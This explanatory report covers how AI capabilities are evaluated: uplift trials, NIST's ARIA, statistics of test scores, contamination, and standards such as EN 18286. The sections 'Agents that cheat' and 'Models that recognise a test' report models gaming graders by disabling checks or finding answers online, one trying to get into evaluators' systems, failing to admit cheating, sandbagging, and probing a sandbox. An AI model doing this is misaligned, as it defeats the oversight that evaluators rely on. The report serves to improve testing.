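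Other results favoured AI. In the cell culture task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. When the researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The researchers also pooled the tasks and estimated that AI raised the success rate on a typical task about 1.4-fold, but the plausible range runs from a modest reduction to a 2.6-fold increase. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

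The models were most useful when participants needed clear step-by-step instructions. They did worse with DNA assembly, often giving wrong sequences or recommending the wrong materials. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because handling cells is easier to learn by watching than by reading. The 2025 models are more than a year old. Newer models may make fewer mistakes with sequences, and people may become better at using them. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate.

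The trial may also have made the work too easy, because participants did not have to set up a laboratory or obtain suspicious materials, and they did the tasks separately, without carrying their own products from one stage to the next. A real attacker would face those obstacles, and AI might or might not help with them.

Studies of work on a computer have found much larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), AI raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The average score on one coding task was 0.78 with AI and 0.17 without it, but AI made no clear difference on long virology questions. In a study by AISI, non-experts who used AI to write a protocol for recovering a virus had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible one as people who used only the internet. However, the Active Site trial suggests that much of this advantage can disappear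 in the laboratory.

AISI has also studied novices in the laboratory, but it has published only a brief summary. The novices could complete difficult tasks with AI, and those who used it more during the experiment were more likely to succeed. The summary does not give the number of participants or the success rate of a group without AI, so it provides no estimate of how much AI improved their performance. The heavier users may also have succeeded more often because they were more determined, which could lead them both to ask more questions and to work harder. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and success in cell culture.

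The Active Site trial is therefore some evidence against a very large uplift from mid-2025 models, and much weaker evidence about current models. A repeat with those models would need more participants or easier tasks, so that enough people succeed to make the comparison informative.

### NIST's ARIA programme

NIST has tried to involve ordinary users in testing everyday AI products. Its *ARIA Pilot Evaluation Plan* (2024) combines three levels of testing in the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI programme. Model testing gives an application a fixed set of prompts, red-teaming has people try to make it break its rules, and field testing has people use it as they normally would. According to NIST, field testing can show what content people actually encounter and whom it helps or harms.

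Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. The three scenarios involved giving information about a television series without spoilers, suggesting meals that fitted the user's diet, and making travel plans. These harmless tasks stood in for serious problems. A spoiler represented private or dangerous information, and an invented landmark represented any falsehood that a model states confidently. An application could also fail by withholding information it was allowed to give, so refusing everything would not earn a good score.

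Example scores in the pilot report, NIST (2025), show why the levels should be used together. On a scale where ten is the highest risk, one meal planner scored 6.3 with scripted prompts and 2.8 in field testing, while a television application scored 2.3 and 4.3. Scripted tests alone would have overstated the meal planner's risk for ordinary users and understated the television application's. The scores are only a rough guide, since the television script had just three prompts and the field score also includes users' opinions. The conversations were also difficult to judge. In one set of 741 judgements on whether an application had broken its rules, annotators could not tell in 111.

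ARIA addresses part of the Ada Lovelace Institute's criticism because it tests products with the people who might use them. But a meal planner is very different from a system used in a hospital or a benefits office, and a spoiler may be a poor substitute for a dangerous secret that a skilled attacker wants. GovCIO Media's *NIST Launches ARIA to Redefine How AI Is Evaluated* reports that ARIA is not a certification programme and that later versions should let agencies and industries adapt the scores to the risks they are willing to accept.

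### Monitoring after release

Even a realistic test covers a small sample of users for a short time. After release, people find new uses for a system, companies connect it to other software, and the same prompt can produce different answers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) describes the gaps in efforts to track these changes. The CAISI report drew on 87 papers and three workshops with staff from more than ten federal agencies and about 200 outside experts.

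It divides monitoring into six areas:

- whether the system still works as intended
- whether the service runs consistently
- how well it serves the people using it
- whether it is secure against attack and misuse
- whether it follows the rules that apply to it
- what large-scale effects it has on people.

Methods for studying AI systems after release are immature. Companies struggle to notice when a system's performance drifts, and its records may be spread across several firms' computers. Experts repeatedly asked for guidance on methods, including field studies and incident monitoring. The report mainly catalogues these problems, so it gives companies a research agenda more than a procedure. Four of its eight authors had left NIST by the time it appeared, which may make that agenda harder to pursue.

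The shortage of shared information is harder for an institute to solve with research. A developer's records can show what people ask a model, which requests its filters block and which accounts it bans. The deployer, the business that builds the model into a service, may know whether an employee followed the model's advice and whether a customer complained. Someone investigating harm may need both sets of records, but neither company necessarily sees the other's. Giving a government all the conversations would create a new problem, because many are private.

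Institutes' published work appears to draw on little of this material. AISI obtained figures from OpenAI and Anthropic on how far AI had automated their research, and the European Commission has asked both companies about safety incidents. CAISI's workshops gathered experts' views on monitoring, but these can't replace records of use. AISI's persuasion research lacks information on how often campaigns and covert groups already use chatbots on voters. Hackenburg and colleagues report that both do, but part of their evidence is a misuse report that Anthropic chose to publish about its own models.

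## What makes a measurement trustworthy

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview finished The Last Ones, AISI's simulated network attack, in three of ten runs. How far an official can rely on a score like this depends on four things. Precision is how little the score would change if AISI ran the test again. Validity is whether the test measures what its users think it measures, such as the ability to break into real companies. Reproducibility is whether another team using the same method would get a similar result. Elicitation is whether the model had the tools, time and instructions it needed to show what it can do.

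A score can be good in one of these respects and bad in another. For example, running a badly designed test a thousand times gives a very precise score that measures the wrong thing.

### Three runs in ten against six in ten

In May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in six of ten runs. Its success rate appears to have doubled, but ten runs leave a lot of room for luck. Statisticians describe that room with a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. For a success rate based on few runs, the Wilson interval is a good choice:

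(p + z²/(2n) ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With three successes in ten runs, p is 0.3 and the formula becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) ÷ 1.384, which gives an interval of about 11% to 60%. With six successes, it becomes (0.792 ± 0.359) ÷ 1.384, or about 31% to 83%.

Both intervals include every rate from 31% to 60%, so both versions could have a true success rate of, say, 45%. If chance alone had distributed the nine successes among the 20 runs, one version would have beaten the other by three or more successes about 37% of the time. The results on The Last Ones therefore don't establish that the newer version is better, let alone that its success rate doubled. It probably is better, though, because it also finished the Cooling Tower range three times and the first version never did.

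Two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is real. With 40 runs each and the same success rates, the intervals would still just overlap, although chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a hundred times. *Don't Pass@k* (2025) recommends declaring a difference between models only when their intervals do not overlap, a cautious rule that will miss some real improvements.

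Uncertainty matters most when a decision depends on a threshold. Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, give the example of a benchmark on which a score above 25% is supposed to cause concern. Treating 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous would be odd. The first version of Mythos Preview, at 30%, would be over the threshold, but its true rate could easily be below it. Luettgau and colleagues found that most evaluation reports gave no measure of uncertainty. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) describes much the same situation more than a year later, and leaves open whether people would take notice of the uncertainty if they had it.

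### More runs or more tasks

Another hundred runs of The Last Ones would make the interval for that network much narrower, but testers would learn almost nothing about how the model would do on a network with a different layout and different weaknesses. They would need to test it on more networks to find out.

The arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose that testers choose m tasks at random from a large family of similar tasks and run each one k times. The standard error, which is the typical distance between the average score and the model's true average over the whole family, is

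√(B/m + W/(mk))

where B is the variance between tasks and W is the average variance between runs of the same task. More runs per task reduce only the second term.

Suppose a model always solves half the tasks in a task family and never solves the other half. The standard error of its measured success rate is about 22 percentage points if testers run five tasks 20 times each, but five points if they run 100 different tasks once each. Both designs use 100 runs, so an analyst who treated all the runs as independent would report five points for both.

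In February 2026 the US centre and another part of NIST published a report on this problem, NIST AI 800-3. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* summarises it and distinguishes two quantities that evaluators often confuse. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the particular questions in a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the whole population of similar questions. Estimates of generalized accuracy have wider intervals because the choice of questions adds uncertainty. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when there is no good evidence that they differ on similar questions in general.

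Which quantity to use depends on the decision. A company choosing between two models for a fixed list of jobs may need only benchmark accuracy, but a government asking whether a model can attack companies needs generalized accuracy. AISI has too few ranges to estimate generalized accuracy precisely.

### Hierarchical statistical models

Test results usually have several layers. An AI model makes repeated attempts at each task, tasks are grouped into subjects such as cryptography, and the test covers several subjects. A simple average does not account for these layers, but a hierarchical statistical model estimates all of them together.

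AISI's version is HiBayES, a method and free software package that Luettgau and colleagues introduced in 2025. In a simple case with pass-or-fail tasks, it could estimate the chance of success, p, from an equation like this:

log(p/(1 − p)) = overall ability + adjustment for the subject + adjustment for the task

The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, which keeps p between 0 and 1 whatever the adjustments are. The analyst also assumes that the adjustments for different tasks come from a common distribution, and the software estimates its spread. If a model fails a task three times out of three, the estimate for that task will be low but above zero, because results on similar tasks suggest that the model might succeed on a fourth attempt. This is called partial pooling. Because each result partly informs the other estimates, the method can give stable estimates with fewer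 than 20 data points in a group.

HiBayES uses Bayesian statistics. The analyst begins by stating which values are plausible, uses the data to narrow them down, and reports a range of values with a probability attached. Choosing the starting assumptions and checking that the model fits takes more skill than running a conventional test.

AISI's *HiBayES* describes a trial on GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents. Models solved many of its tasks either every time or never, a pattern that conventional methods handle badly. The paper's analysis could still separate task difficulty from the benefit of letting a model reason for longer, and found that this helped some of the four models tested.

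*Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation* compares four ways of calculating uncertainty. Methods that ignored the hierarchical structure of the data gave biased estimates and could produce false differences between AI models. On an agent benchmark, hierarchical models gave estimates of the effect of reasoning that were four times less sensitive to the amount of data than those from the best-known alternative, which resamples whole groups of results. The researchers built their hierarchical models into HiBayES and want others to adopt the approach, so an independent comparison would be useful.

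NIST AI 800-3 recommends a closely related technique, the generalized linear mixed model. NIST tried it on the results of 22 leading language models on three public benchmarks. The estimated scores were similar to simple averages, but the intervals were narrower. The narrower intervals depend on additional assumptions, some of which an analyst can check.

Testers can also use the technique to learn about the test itself. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how difficult the questions were for the models. The labels may be wrong, or different questions may be difficult for people and models. Either way, a tester shouldn't assume that a model that correctly answers the questions labelled "hard" can answer all those labelled "easy".

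NIST gives another example from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. A group of models averaged about 83% on two of the tasks, solving word problems about simple tables and judging whether an argument is logically valid. The models were more consistent when repeating a table problem than when repeating a logic question, but their results varied more from one table problem to the next. A tester who can afford a few more runs should therefore add new table problems rather than repeat old ones. Repeating questions is more worthwhile on the logic task.

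Even a good statistical model cannot make up for missing tasks. AISI's cyber suite, for example, has only six long tasks. Partial pooling can use results from the shorter tasks to help estimate performance on the long ones, but this assumes that ability on short tasks predicts ability on long ones.

AISI has also built a tool, optstop, that determines when a test has run long enough. It keeps sampling where the estimate is uncertain and stops where the uncertainty interval is narrow or no longer changing. In trials on public benchmarks, it cut the number of planned runs by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores, according to AISI's *Optimal stopping*. The savings would be smaller for a test with fewer planned runs. The tool requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%, because testers may be looking for even a single success at a dangerous task.

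### NIST's draft guidance on benchmarks

NIST has also drafted practical guidance, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models* (NIST AI 800-2). It published the draft on 30 January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. An international guide still cited the draft in July, and NIST does not appear to have issued a final version since.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* gives guidance on tests in which software gives a model a fixed set of tasks and grades the results. NIST wrote it mainly for technical staff at companies that develop or use AI and at independent evaluators. It acknowledges that such tests cannot answer every question, but says they are useful when time, expertise or resources are short.

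The draft divides the work into three stages. Evaluators first decide what they want to know and choose a benchmark that measures it. They then set up and run the test. Finally, they analyse the results and report them in enough detail for others to judge them. According to DCOD's *Agents IA* (2026), that detail includes settings such as how much reasoning effort the model used and its "temperature", which controls how random its answers are. Evaluators should also set budgets, for example 500,000 weighted tokens for an agent.

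Testing models with the same budget makes a comparison fairer, but the budget may be too small to show everything a model can do. AISI allowed Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens for each run of The Last Ones, 200 times as many as in that example. The right budget depends on whether the tester wants to compare products at a similar cost or find the limit of what one product can do.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government institutes, wrote the guide that cited the draft in July, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The guide is for independent evaluators who use tests that others have built. It recommends always grading different models' answers in the same way, but allows evaluators to give each model different prompts if they want to see its best performance, since a prompt that suits one model may be poor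 for another.

The network also warns that automation can skew what evaluators choose to measure towards abilities that a machine can easily score. Another language model often does the grading, and it can make systematic mistakes, so evaluators should compare its grades with human judgements on a representative sample.

In comments on NIST's draft, researchers at Princeton University argued that accuracy is necessary but insufficient, and that reliability should be a separate objective. Suppose two models both score 80%. One always fails the same fifth of the questions, while the other has a one-in-five chance of failing each question. An office can learn which tasks not to give the first model, but it has to check everything the second one does.

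An unrecorded setting can easily spoil a comparison between test scores. NIST's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* reports that the US centre was running SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, with internet access, while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation did not clearly specify either. The centre discovered the difference only by reading transcripts that other evaluators had posted, and without them it might have gone on comparing scores obtained under different conditions.

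### Test questions seen in training

Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where many benchmarks are available. A model that has seen the questions may remember the answers. Even training on the format of a test can raise a score, according to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The model then looks more capable than it would be on a new problem, and repeating the test will not reveal the mistake because the model will remember the answers every time.

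Outside testers can rarely search a model's training data for test questions. As a partial remedy, a test's designers can put a "canary string", a unique sequence of characters, in the test's files. A model that can reproduce the string was probably trained on those files. The test may still have leaked even if the model can't reproduce the string, because somebody could have copied the questions without it.

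A stronger remedy is to keep the questions secret, as NIST does in its AI Technology Evaluation, a testbed with "sequestered" data. Its first tests cover quantum science, genomics and public safety, for models that handle both images and text. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program*, an organisation with expert knowledge can submit a dataset and find out how leading models perform on it, and a developer can submit a model and see how it compares with others on the same measures.

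NIST says that sequestering test data ensures nobody uses it to train a model. This is easiest to enforce when NIST runs the model on its own machines, since a developer that hosts the model can record the questions. Secrecy does not ensure that the questions measure the right thing, and it prevents outsiders from checking them for mistakes. Any researcher can examine the odd results on GPQA-Diamond, but only NIST and the organisation that supplied the data may be able to do so for a sequestered test.

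Scale keeps the data for DualChem, its 600-question chemistry benchmark, out of circulation. Scale's Max Fenkell told FedScoop that governments need tests of their own because models "overfit" to widely distributed ones. The argument is sound, though Fenkell has an interest in making it because Scale builds tests.

### Weak elicitation

Memorised answers make a model look more capable than it is, and weak elicitation makes it look less capable. Elicitation is often weak because the token budget is too small, as AISI's tests with larger budgets showed. Tasks that take human experts longer also need more tokens, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents*, so a fixed limit understates ability most on the hardest tasks.

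A pass rate counts both faulty tools and unwanted refusals as failures by the model, so testers have to read the transcripts to find out what happened. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* describes a study of 6,390 transcripts of agents at work, which contained both problems.

Testers can raise the budget until the score stops improving. METR (2026) suggests that a plain score is enough if extra spending makes little difference, but that testers need a measure that accounts for spending if the difference is large. A graph of success against cost would be more informative than either number alone, because it would show officials whether a model that fails at $10 succeeds at $1,000, an amount some attackers would pay.

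Elicitation can also go too far. If testers keep adjusting prompts on the tasks they will use for the final score, they may find instructions that work only on those tasks. They can avoid this by developing the prompts on one set of tasks and measuring the model on another. According to the network's guide, evaluators should record each change, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

### Agents that cheat

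An agent with tools can sometimes pass a test without having the ability it measures. In November 2025 CAISI, as the US centre was then called, published the results of a search through its past tests for such cases. It defined cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how the evaluators implemented it, in a way that undermines the measurement. The definition does not require intent to deceive.

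CAISI found two kinds of cheating on evaluations. In "solution contamination", the model gets access to the answer. On Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, models searched the internet for published walkthroughs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up later versions of the software that already included the bug fix. In "grader gaming", the model satisfies the scoring system without doing the task. Some models passed coding tests by disabling the checks that would have failed them. CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench asks models to exploit a known flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed instead.

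| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Share of runs that succeeded by cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Searched for answers online | At least 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Looked up or installed later versions of the code | At least 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabled checks | At least 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (internal version) | Crashed the server instead of exploiting the flaw | At least 4.8% |

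Most of these rates are too low to change a ranking, but a rate of 4.8% could easily reverse the order of two models with similar scores. The rates also come from models that are at least a year old.

AISI's more recent study, *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, counted attempts to cheat instead of successes. All five models it covered, from OpenAI and Anthropic, sometimes tried to cheat on cyber tasks. GPT-5.4 did so in 14.1% of cases, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. More capable models did not cheat consistently more or less often, and AISI thinks the way a developer trains a model has a large influence. In one test that a configuration error had made impossible to solve, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems.

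Asking the models about their cheating was not a reliable check. They did not consistently admit it, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often did not mention it either. In some cases a model considered whether an action would be cheating and then did it anyway.

Testers can remove many of the opportunities to cheat. CAISI decided to run its coding tests offline and to limit internet access in its cyber tests to installing software and visiting an approved list of websites. It also rewrote unclear rules. Under the new CVE-Bench instructions to the model, crashing the server without exploiting the specified flaw counts as a failure. However, real attackers search the internet and read source code, so a test that bans this may underestimate how much a model could help them. CAISI's old rules seemed to forbid downloading the target's source code, but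 the new ones allow it.

CAISI looks for the remaining cheating by having language models read the transcripts and flag suspicious runs for people to check. The reviewing models became more accurate when CAISI gave them the intended solution and examples of what to look for. AISI uses a similar monitor, and its staff also review transcripts by hand for all its published capability tests. To the best of AISI's knowledge, no undetected cheating has inflated those results, but nobody can count the cases reviewers missed. Reviewing transcripts also takes time, which is scarce before a launch. AISI notes that cheating significantly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

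### Models that recognise a test

A model that can tell it is being tested may behave differently. It could follow rules that it would break elsewhere, or break rules because it thinks the targets are imaginary. It could also deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI has direct evidence that an agent can learn a lot about its surroundings, because the agent OpenClaw identified the institute from inside a sandbox. It is much harder to show that recognising a test changed a particular score, because nobody can observe what the model would have done if it had not noticed.

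The problem is most serious in tests of behaviour, such as AISI's supply-chain test of GPT-6 Astra. Success in a capability test is more trustworthy evidence, because a model that takes over a simulated network has shown that it can do so, whether or not it believed the network was real. But a failure could mean that the model held back.

Testers can make simulations more realistic and remove obvious clues, such as file names that contain the word "test". They can also run the same task with and without those clues. If the model behaves the same way in both cases, the clues probably do not matter, although it may have noticed others. The model's reasoning can show that it suspects a test, but the lack of any mention is weak evidence that it does not, because the reasoning in AISI's study often left out the cheating. In 2025 AISI also ran an "auditing game" to compare ten methods of detecting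 sandbagging.

None of these remedies is complete, and more test runs cannot replace them. If a model recognises that it is in a simulation, a thousand runs will measure precisely how it behaves there, but it may behave differently in real use.

### Tests that are too easy for new models

A test is saturated when the best models all score so highly that it no longer separates them, as has largely happened with AISI's undefended cyber ranges. A test that is too hard also fails to separate models, because they all score zero.

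A perfect score still leaves uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra completed Zero Energy in 12 out of 12 runs, but the Wilson interval for its success rate is about 76% to 100%, so the model might still fail one attempt in five.

When a test saturates, institutes can build a harder one, but a good test can take months to build. They can also get more information from the existing test by recording the time and money that each success takes. On Zero Energy, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had the same success rate, but GPT-6 Astra's median run cost about two and a half times as much. Costs will also become less informative as they fall, because a very cheap success gives little idea of what the model could do with a large budget.

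Evaluators can also check a test's range of difficulty before they rely on it. Scale says that about 30 leading models averaged roughly 50% on DualChem and the best scored about 67%, so the benchmark still has room to distinguish stronger models. Replacing a test interrupts any trend it was tracking, but institutes can run the old and new tests on the same models for a while to see how the scores relate.

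### Inspect and the value of shared software

Two teams that write their own testing software can get different results from the same questions, since one may format a prompt differently or accept an answer that the other rejects. AISI built a common framework, Inspect, and released it as open-source software in April 2024. It has four main parts:

- The dataset contains the tasks, usually with the correct answers or instructions for grading.
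- The solver controls how the model tackles each task. It can be a single prompt, or an agent that uses tools over many steps.
- The scorer grades the result, for example by checking for hidden text or asking another model to apply a marking guide.
- The log records the settings, the model's messages and actions, and the scores.

Suppose a team wants to test a model's chemistry knowledge. The dataset contains 200 questions and answers, the solver prompts the model to reason step by step, and the scorer compares the model's final choice with the right answer. To test another model, the team changes only one setting. To find out whether a search tool helps, it changes only the solver. Inspect can repeat the set of questions several times, and each repetition is called an "epoch".

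The US centre also runs its evaluations on Inspect and used it to build its system for detecting cheating, according to NIST's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale*. The international network recommends Inspect and Moonshot, a tool from Singapore, to independent evaluators as sources of ready-made benchmarks. In November 2024 AISI released Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of tests. It has since added Inspect Scout, which analyses transcripts, and Transect, which helps evaluators follow an agent's work and check their interpretation against the record.

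Shared software makes replication much easier and saves small organisations from building everything themselves. A second team can run the same code with the same settings, and if its score differs, the two teams can compare logs to find out why. But the second team still needs the same version of the model, and developers change and withdraw versions. If the tasks are secret, the second team may not be able to repeat the test at all.

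Replicating a result does not show that the test is valid, because teams that share a scorer also share its mistakes. CAISI's original CVE-Bench scorer, for example, would have counted a crashed server as a successful attack in any laboratory that used it. Agreement between teams may then make the result look more certain than it is. A team using a different test of the same ability would be more likely to find the error, although its scores would be harder to compare.

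## How test methods become technical standards

Shared software makes it easier for two laboratories to run the same test, but neither has to use it, and a customer who wants a model tested that way has no agreed document to cite in a contract. A technical standard can provide one. Experts draft standards in committees, national standards bodies vote on them, and contracts and laws can then cite them. This usually takes years, while a cyber test can go from very hard to too easy in months, so it matters which parts of testing a committee tries to write into a standard.

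### From laboratory practice to legal effect

A test method starts as one laboratory's practice. CAISI, for example, first checked transcripts from its own tests for cheating. It then published advice on how others could do the same. This turned the practice into a guideline, which anyone can follow but only its publisher has agreed to.

To turn the guideline into a standard, someone has to propose it to a standards body. If the members accept the proposal, a committee drafts a text, circulates it for comment and puts it to a vote. Once the standard is published, a hospital could require its suppliers to test their software according to it, and a law could allow such tests as evidence that a company has met its duties.

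No institute's method for testing frontier models appears to have completed this route. The first standard to gain legal effect under the EU's AI Act, EN 18286, covers the company procedures a provider of AI systems should use to manage quality, which here means complying with the Act. Two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, produced it through their joint AI committee, JTC 21. The dates below come from European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a note last updated in October 2026, from iTeh Standards' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) and from Digital Policy Alert.

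| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission requests standards for high-risk AI systems by April 2025 |
| June 2025 | With the first deadline missed, the Commission extends it to August 2025, which the standards bodies also miss |
| October 2025 | The draft of EN 18286 goes to national members for enquiry, the stage for public comment |
| 11 June 2026 | The vote on formal approval closes |
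| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The standard gains legal effect |

The process took 41 months from the request to legal effect, including a full year after the draft was ready for comment.

The national standards bodies that belong to CEN and CENELEC vote on European standards. They come from 34 countries, seven of them outside the EU, including the United Kingdom and Türkiye. Once a standard passes, every member must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. Experts from companies, universities and campaign groups write the drafts, but they join the committee through their national bodies. European Commission officials attend as observers and cannot vote. Government institutes cannot vote either, so an AISI scientist who wanted to influence a European standard would normally have to go through BSI, the British standards body.

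### Procedures, test methods and pass marks

Suppose a company sells software that ranks job applicants. A process standard specifies the procedures the company needs, such as who approves a new version and how staff handle complaints. A measurement standard specifies how to test the software, such as how to choose sample applications, count errors and report the uncertainty. A performance threshold is the result the software must achieve, such as wrongly rejecting no more than 2% of qualified applicants.

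EN 18286 is a process standard. According to iTeh Standards, which reproduces part of the October 2025 draft, it covers management responsibilities, data, suppliers, changes to a system, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. The draft's clause on verification and validation, the checks that a system meets its requirements and suits its purpose, was about one page long. The draft did not require companies to use any other standard, so a company could have followed it carefully and still chosen a weak test.

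The European Commission has also asked for standards on accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to its *General FAQ*. These need more precise test methods, and perhaps pass marks. None had gained legal effect by October 2026. The Commission will judge them against a checklist that includes reproducible tests and wording that leaves no room for arbitrary choices. About a dozen officials used the checklist to review all the drafts in February 2025, and one of the main problems they found was the level of detail in the technical requirements.

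Unsurprisingly, a process standard was ready first. A rule that a named manager must approve each release suits almost any AI system and will still make sense when the models change. A measurement standard needs a method that different laboratories can repeat, which is difficult when developers withdraw model versions and agents find ways to cheat. Thresholds are even harder to set because they require agreement on how much harm is acceptable. AISI can measure how many hours an expert needs to break a model's safeguards, but no measurement can show whether seven hours is enough for a model with extensive knowledge of viruses.

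An auditor who certifies a company against a process standard confirms that the company has the required procedures and follows them. Good procedures make a dangerous product less likely, but a customer who wants to know how often the product fails still needs a test result.

### The American route: frameworks and zero drafts

NIST's best-known AI guideline is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. It groups AI risk management under four headings (govern, map, measure and manage) and lets organisations choose their own tests and limits. It is voluntary, but Iyer (2024) reports in *From Safety to Innovation* that Japan modelled guidelines on it. NIST's *Super intelligence* page still listed the framework in September 2026, along with a planned version for critical infrastructure.

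In the United States, private organisations write most industry standards, with contributions from government scientists. NIST usually contributes research and expert advice, but in March 2025 it started a pilot project to contribute nearly complete texts, called "zero drafts". Dunietz, who leads NIST's AI standards group, describes this in *AI Standards Zero Drafts* as work done before formal standardisation begins. Dunietz says that people in the field had repeatedly told NIST that they needed some standards urgently and that standards committees needed a much wider range of expertise. These needs conflict because consulting more people usually takes longer.

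NIST says it begins the zero draft process by asking which topics matter most and how broad each document should be. For each draft, it then publishes an outline, collects comments, writes a full text and revises it after more comments. Finally, it submits the text to a standards organisation as a proposal, and expects it to change again there.

NIST chose two of the four topics it had first offered. One draft, on the public documentation of models and datasets, lists the information that developers should or could disclose. NIST published it in July 2026, 16 months after announcing the project, and took comments until 16 September. The other draft, on testing and evaluation, was still an outline at the end of July. A task group in NIST's AI consortium is to help develop it, according to ExecutiveGov. The two topics left out were technical measures against the risks of AI-generated content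 and common terms for the parts of an AI system.

The testing draft is the more relevant one for government institutes, but it will not prescribe particular test methods. NIST wants it to give organisations a general framework for deciding what to test, setting requirements for a system and identifying the limits of their methods. Such a standard might require evaluators to show that a test measures what it is meant to measure, but it probably would not require them to search transcripts for cheating or specify how to do so.

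NIST's work on agents is at an earlier stage. In February 2026 it launched the AI Agent Standards Initiative. According to CAISI, the initiative has three parts: support for industry-led standards and American leadership in international bodies, open-source protocols that let agents work together, and research on agent security and identity.

If an AI agent orders supplies for a company, the seller needs to know whom the agent represents and how much it may spend. Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security* describes a NIST concept paper of 5 February that proposes to demonstrate solutions to this problem with commercially available products and publish a practical guide. The guide would help honest companies identify their agents, but it would be less useful against agents like the one in AISI's July incident, which invented identities to get its code accepted, unless websites began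 to turn away anyone who could not prove who they were.

Congress may give NIST more of this work. A bill introduced on 22 October 2026 would direct it to develop voluntary standards with industry for using AI to defend critical infrastructure and for protecting models from "distillation attacks", in which outsiders extract a model's valuable abilities. MeriTalk reports that the bill would require NIST to publish the distillation standards within a year of establishing them but sets no deadline for developing them.

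### The British bodies

Britain divides this work among several organisations. BSI publishes British standards and represents the country in European and international committees. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) is the national measurement laboratory, as NIST is in the United States. In 2022 the Alan Turing Institute, a research institute for data science and AI, launched the AI Standards Hub with BSI and NPL. The Hub keeps a database of AI standards and offers training and events for people who want to use standards or help write them, but it does not write standards itself.

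AISI is responsible for testing frontier models, so a British test method has to pass to another organisation before it can become a standard. NIST has testers, measurement scientists and standards specialists in one agency, which should make the process easier, but outside bodies still hold the formal vote. AISI is also to propose voluntary standards to the G20. These would start outside the usual committees, so companies could adopt them sooner, but national standards bodies would not have agreed to them.

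Britain has remained part of the European standards system since Brexit through BSI's membership of CEN and CENELEC. BSI announced EN 18286 in July 2026 (*EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management*, 2026). British companies that sell high-risk AI in the EU can use the standard to meet the EU AI Act, which does not apply in Britain.

### Harmonised standards and the delay to the AI Act

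The AI Act states in general terms what high-risk systems must achieve. These are systems that could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights, such as software used in hiring, policing or critical infrastructure. Harmonised standards supply the technical detail. The European Commission requests them, European standards organisations write them, and the Commission checks whether they fit the law. If it is satisfied, it publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

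That reference gives the standard its legal effect, the presumption of conformity. If a provider follows the standard, authorities presume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers, and must prove otherwise if they disagree. An annex to each standard lists those requirements. EN 18286 covers the quality management system that Article 17 of the Act requires, so following it creates no presumption that the provider's software is accurate or secure.

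Harmonised standards are voluntary, and providers may show in some other way that they comply with a compulsory rule. This takes more work and leaves them less certain of the outcome, so following the standard often becomes the normal way to comply.

CEN and CENELEC set up JTC 21 in June 2021. By 2026 it had published 18 standards and was developing 35, according to Portail Qualité, a Luxembourg government site. But its publications include technical reports and a standard on the skills of AI ethicists, and only EN 18286 had legal effect under the Act in October.

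CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes the exceptional steps the two organisations took after the second missed deadline. A small group of experts already active in the committee would finish the six most delayed drafts. A standard that received a positive response at enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with any comments in the next version. The organisations aimed to have the standards ready by the last quarter of 2026.

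CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows that the draft standard on risk management went to enquiry only in May 2026. If it moves at the same pace as EN 18286, it would gain legal effect around May 2027.

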